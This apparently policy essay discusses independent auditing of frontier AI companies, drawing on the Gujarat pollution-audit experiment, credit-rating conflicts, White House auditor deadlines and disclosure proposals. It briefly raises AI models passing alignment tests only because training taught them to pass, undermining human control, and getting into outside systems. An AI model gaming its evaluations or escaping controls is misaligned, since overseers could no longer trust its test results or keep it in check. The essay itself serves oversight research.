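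3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks of the same group.

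Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. This is encouraging for audit reform because it suggests that the same people will behave differently when they no longer depend on the client.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. These plants also faced the harshest penalties, since the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off power or water when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over it. The average drop depends partly on a few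 extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. Higher pay would probably have achieved little by itself, since auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. With random assignment but no re-checks, plants could still have bribed their auditors.

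Two years is also a short period, and the researchers warn that the staff who did the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A company that sells bonds usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely the company is to repay them. The agency therefore has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, and the evidence on how much this conflict matters is mixed.

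Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of bias in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have had better information than its issued ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

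But a rating agency cannot sell ratings that investors don't trust. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested the effect of this incentive in 2003 using about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They compared the timing of downgrades with earlier movements in bond prices and concluded that concern for reputation mattered much more than conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues also found a little evidence of this incentive in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat more.

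These findings may fit together because ordinary companies default often enough for investors to learn which rating agencies are reliable, whereas the complicated financial products of the 2000s had almost no record of failure until many failed at once. Ratings of catastrophic AI risk are more like ratings of those products, so an AI auditor's concern for its reputation is probably a weak safeguard.

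### The same four changes for AI companies

| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body draws the auditor from an approved list | Very few organisations are qualified |
| Central payment | Companies pay into a shared fund that sets the fees | Somebody has to run it, and companies have to join |
| Random re-checks | A second team re-runs a fifth of the published results | This works for test scores but not for risk ratings |
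| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more when re-checks confirm their figures | It rewards agreement even if both teams use a bad test |

Re-checks are probably the easiest kind of third-party audit to copy. Suppose a system card contains five misreported results, and each published result has an independent one in five chance of being re-checked. The second team would have a 67% chance of examining at least one misreported result. With ten misreported results, the chance would be 89%. The company wouldn't know in advance which results it could safely misreport.

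Random assignment needs some adjustment. Duflo and colleagues point out that assignments of more than a year may be better when auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. Auditors surely need that time at an AI company, where they have to understand the internal tools and monitoring before checking them.

A shared fund would not need an unusual amount of money by the industry's standards. Anthropic and Accenture already plan to invest billions of dollars in evaluation, but Anthropic would still choose its evaluator. If the same money went through a fund that Anthropic didn't control, the evaluator could write a critical report without losing income.

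Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants. If a company faces no consequences when its honest uncertainty range includes a capability threshold, better audits will improve its reports but may not change what it does.

### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as part of carrying out a voluntary accord they signed in September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from getting into outside systems. An internal team should check the controls, an independent "auditor or evaluator" should assess whether they work, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports.

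The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

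As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start a month before the minimum standards are due, and those standards are internal. A company could therefore choose its auditor, pay it, and write the criteria it applies. The old system in Gujarat at least had legal limits that the plants couldn't change, and its reports went to a regulator, whereas these go to the company's own board.

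The auditors' task is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That could include checking whether a risk report understates its uncertainty, but none of the commitments with deadlines requires anyone to do this or to publish the auditors' findings.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* likewise describes the result as self-regulation. The commitments could still lead to something stronger, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

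Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work. Congress addressed it for financial auditing in 2002 by putting the auditors of US public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may practise, investigates bad audits and sets fines. But Congress left the basic conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. A proposal to make companies change auditors regularly failed even though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it.

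### Saying how thorough an audit was

An auditor's statement that it "found no problems" means little unless readers know how hard the auditor looked. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to express this. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI is a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and aims to make audits of frontier AI companies routine.

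Assurance levels like these separate a finding from the confidence behind it, which one-word risk ratings do not. An auditor could report that the evidence supports a "low" risk rating, but only at the lowest level of assurance. Headlines could still include the rating without the assurance level, as they have omitted other qualifications.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed disclosure. An audit card would state who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It would also give the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations. An auditor could add this to an existing report instead of publishing a separate document.

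Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025 to see how much of this evaluators already disclosed. Each item got 0 if the report left it out, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated and 1.30 for limitations, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the company chose and paid the evaluators.

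Third-party evaluators did no better than companies on that last item. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute scored zero. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, and practice has since improved. For example, METR now states what a company could veto or redact. But readers of the older reports couldn't judge whether an evaluator had reason to be lenient or how much time it had for the evaluation.

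Governments have begun to ask for similar information. Members of an international network of public AI safety and measurement institutes are publishing advice for evaluators, and ISED Canada wrote the section on what to share. That section recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the developer and, when an AI model did the grading, say how extensively humans checked the grades. Information about these checks would help readers estimate a systematic error that the confidence interval doesn't include.

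The guidance also says an evaluator might give the public a summary, trusted government bodies more sensitive details, and the developer a full list of weaknesses to fix. The evaluator should withhold hazardous questions and successful methods of getting past safeguards. It should also keep much of each test private so that companies can't train on it, though ISED Canada says evaluators still disagree about how much.

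Testing a model on private questions can give a rough estimate of how much contamination inflates its public score. If a model gets 85 of 100 public questions right and 70 of 100 similar private ones, the gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 26. A company that reported only the public score would omit an error probably larger than that score's margin of sampling error, which is about 7 points. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. An outside body could arrange this by writing all the questions together and dividing them at random.

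### Whether there is anything to audit yet

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to support the audits people are discussing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. No company has made public claims that cover all the important questions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would undermine human control, and a model might score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass.

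Cotra concludes that outsiders should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, by forming their own hypotheses about a risk and looking for ways to test them. They should then publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that readers need only trust them not to lie, without having to rely on their judgement on hard questions.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Rival companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could join the debate. People could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

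That last reason is another answer to Desai's question. A second team checked the auditors in Gujarat, but under Cotra's proposal any competent reader could check them, at no cost to the regulator. This would be particularly useful for uncertainty, since a reader with the underlying results can recompute an interval or add an omitted error without permission.

The proposal is hardest to carry out where the evidence is most valuable. Cotra gives METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack as a good example, although the report left out the prompts and code. Redactions made METR's November study of Anthropic much less transparent.

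Cotra's objection is strongest against auditing a broad claim such as "the risk is low", and much weaker against auditing the many narrower claims in the same documents. An auditor could have found the missing survey answer in Anthropic's February report by checking whether there were 16 answers. Anyone with the logs could have discovered, long before eleven months had passed, that the company's biology filters weren't running on some conversations. An auditor can also check whether a company picked its best prompt using the same questions it reported results on, or whether a reported interval accounts for the choice of questions as well as the randomness of the answers.

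Audits might also make claims more precise. If a standard required every risk rating to come with a range, a time period and a list of the errors included, auditors could start by checking only that these were present. Companies would then make the kind of claim that Cotra says is missing, and evaluators could test it.

Starting audits early is dangerous because a company could advertise a clean audit of its arithmetic as proof that its models are safe. The sensible compromise is to audit calculations, records and controls now, and to leave the overall level of risk to open investigations of the kind Cotra describes. Auditors should state plainly in their reports which of these they cover.

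### Too few auditors, and errors they share with companies

In its first year, the Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms for 473 plants, but only a few organisations have experience testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. METR's study of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks. If six companies each released a major model every two months, and each model needed that much work, the audits would occupy about eight such teams full time all year. Cybersecurity and consulting firms can supply more people, and many of them already know how to check records and controls, but judging whether a biology test measures the right thing takes much rarer skills.

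Random assignment is also less effective with so few evaluators. A company that repeatedly deals with the same three or four organisations can still build friendly relationships with all of them or offer their staff jobs.

Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold evidence than to withhold uncertainty, because an auditor who can't reveal a company's methods can nearly always say how wide the range for an estimate should be. METR, for example, could publish its range for Anthropic's pace of progress while much of the evidence stayed secret.

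Errors that the auditor and the company share are the hardest to catch. In Gujarat, engineering colleges re-checked the auditors' readings using the same equipment and procedures. This was ideal for detecting lies, but if the equipment had always read 20% too low, every re-check would have had the same error.

The same thing can happen with AI tests. Suppose a company and an auditor each measure a model with a sampling error of 5 points, and both use a test with a systematic error of typical size 8.7. Each result alone has a standard deviation of about 10. Averaging the two reduces the sampling error but leaves the systematic error untouched:

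√(8.7² + 5²/2) = 9.4

The second measurement has barely reduced the uncertainty. If all the errors had been independent, the standard deviation of the average would have been 7.1. Yet the two results will typically be only about 7 points apart, and a reader may mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

Auditors can reduce this problem by designing their own test, choosing their own prompts and recording their estimate before they see the company's. This costs more than re-running the company's code, and the results will agree less often. A disagreement would give readers some idea of the systematic error, provided the auditor publishes both figures and doesn't settle on one with the company first.
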